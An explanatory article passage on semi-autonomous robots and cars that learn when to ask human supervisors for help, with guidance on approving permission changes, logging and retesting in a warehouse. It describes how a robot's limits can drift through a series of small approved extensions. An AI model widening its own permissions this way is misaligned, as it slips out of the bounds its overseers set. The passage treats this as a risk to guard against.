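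In simulated drives around Amherst, Massachusetts, the system learned the best level for every situation it could reach, whether the simulated person was perfectly consistent or reacted randomly a fifth of the time. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 reactions brought the cost well below that of a car that always drove under supervision. The car also learned to avoid the town centre, where it would have needed a lot of help.

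No human took part in these experiments. The gate was also simulated, by adding the unsupervised level when the predicted chance of an override fell below 15%, or below 5% for passing an obstacle. The results show that the learning works when people follow fixed rules, but not whether real supervisors would judge well when to add that level.

Real people are less consistent. In data from two safety drivers in a prototype car, different features were associated with each driver's overrides, and some features had opposite effects. Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, had proposed a remedy for feedback that looks random. The system searches for something it can sense but has left out of its model, such as a vehicle waiting behind, and adds it if that improves the model's predictions. In the later simulations, this let the car learn the right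 level with fewer interventions.

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the model to supervisors whose behaviour changes while the system is in use, such as a packer who starts alert at eight and is exhausted by four.

In a related line of research, the supervisor decides whether to change the machine's autonomy. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that a machine can derive useful indicators of its competence from what it knows about the world, itself and its ability to do the task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, apply this to a robot that predicts what it should observe as it drives. When its observations differ enough from its predictions, it simulates the rest of the task again and reports its new confidence on a scale from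 "very bad" to "very good". The supervisor can then give it more or less autonomy. Conlon and colleagues tested the method in simulated and real navigation, with a small demonstration involving a supervisor.

### Fewer requests or gradual loosening?

The argument for letting machines propose or even make changes to their permissions is that cautious first rules produce needless requests, and people rarely revise a rule once they are used to working around it. A robot that has asked about empty trolleys 300 times also has better records of those requests than anyone on the shift.

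The danger is that the limits move without anyone deciding where they should end up. Suppose a robot proposes every month to push trolleys 10% further, and the manager approves each time because the change is small. After a year, the 2 m limit has become 6.3 m, which the manager would have refused at the start.

Feedback can also mislead. When nobody overrides a robot, the packer may have been satisfied, or may have been taping a carton and not watching. In one of the examples by Basich and colleagues, a driver overrides a car that is safely waiting because another car is waiting behind. A system that learns from this driver's overrides learns when the driver is embarrassed as well as when the car is unsafe. And if the robots had permission to lift fallen totes, they would record a success even when a tote held a damaged battery, because the battery catches fire later, at the bench.

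On balance, machines should be free to restrict their own permissions but only to propose extending them, at least for actions that could injure someone. A robot that chooses between two rolls of tape can safely learn when to stop asking. Basich and colleagues suggest a similar division when they separate fixed constraints, such as legal ones, from tentative ones that may change with experience. The manager can mark each rule on the sheet as fixed or tentative. Rule 3 is fixed because the robots will never see the evidence for it.

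Each proposal to change a tentative rule should show the original limit next to the current one, and the manager should set a maximum that the limit can't exceed, even through a series of small increases. A refused proposal may be resubmitted only with new evidence. Proposals should go to the manager once a month, because a packer who is busy packing is the wrong person to decide them.

After 300 approvals in a row, which take 75 nights at four trolley pushes a night, the 300-trial bound suggests that packers would refuse fewer than 1% of pushes. If staged requests show that packers notice only 70% of dangerous pushes, up to about 1.4% of all pushes may be dangerous. That may be low enough to stop requiring approval in a wide aisle where people never walk, but not at the packing bench.

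### Logs, approved changes and retesting

All of this requires a good log. For each request, the log should record the image, the proposed action, the answer, the response time and what the robot then did. It should also record blocked actions. It should include the versions of the sheet and software in use, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change caused a problem. If packers expect the manager to use the log against them, they will refuse everything to be safe, so the manager should use it mainly to find bad requests.

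Each change to a permission needs its own short record of the old and new wording, the reason, the evidence, who approved it, and an expiry date. One robot should work under the new rule for a week before the other three do, and the old rule should be ready to restore.

The tests to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A number in one rule | Both sides of that limit, and any rule that can conflict with it |
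| The planner or its AI model | All request tests, wrong answers, and a sample of every boundary |
| The checker or its map | Every boundary |
| Brakes, wheels, scanner or heaviest load | Stopping distances and the maker's tests of the safety functions |
| Handset, network or staffing | Late answers, missing answers and lost connections |

A supplier's description of an update is a poor guide to what needs testing. The conflict that led Waymo's vehicles to pass school buses appeared after a release that changed how they predicted the behavior of other road users. A tester who relied on the release notes would probably not have thought to test the vehicles around school buses.

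The count of clean trials also starts again with a new planner, because the earlier trials tested the old software. Most sites can't stage 300 situations after every update, but they can run thousands of logged images through the new planner overnight, check whether it asks for help on the right ones, and then stage perhaps forty situations on the floor. The physical tests are still needed because the replay can't show whether the robot brakes late or drops a tote. The staged situations should include every past incident and some situations that the supplier has never seen and so can't have trained for.

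Adding machines is also a change, even if the software and the sheet stay the same, as Waymo learned from its confirmation checks. A manager who goes from four robots to twelve should repeat the tests in which all the robots need help at once.
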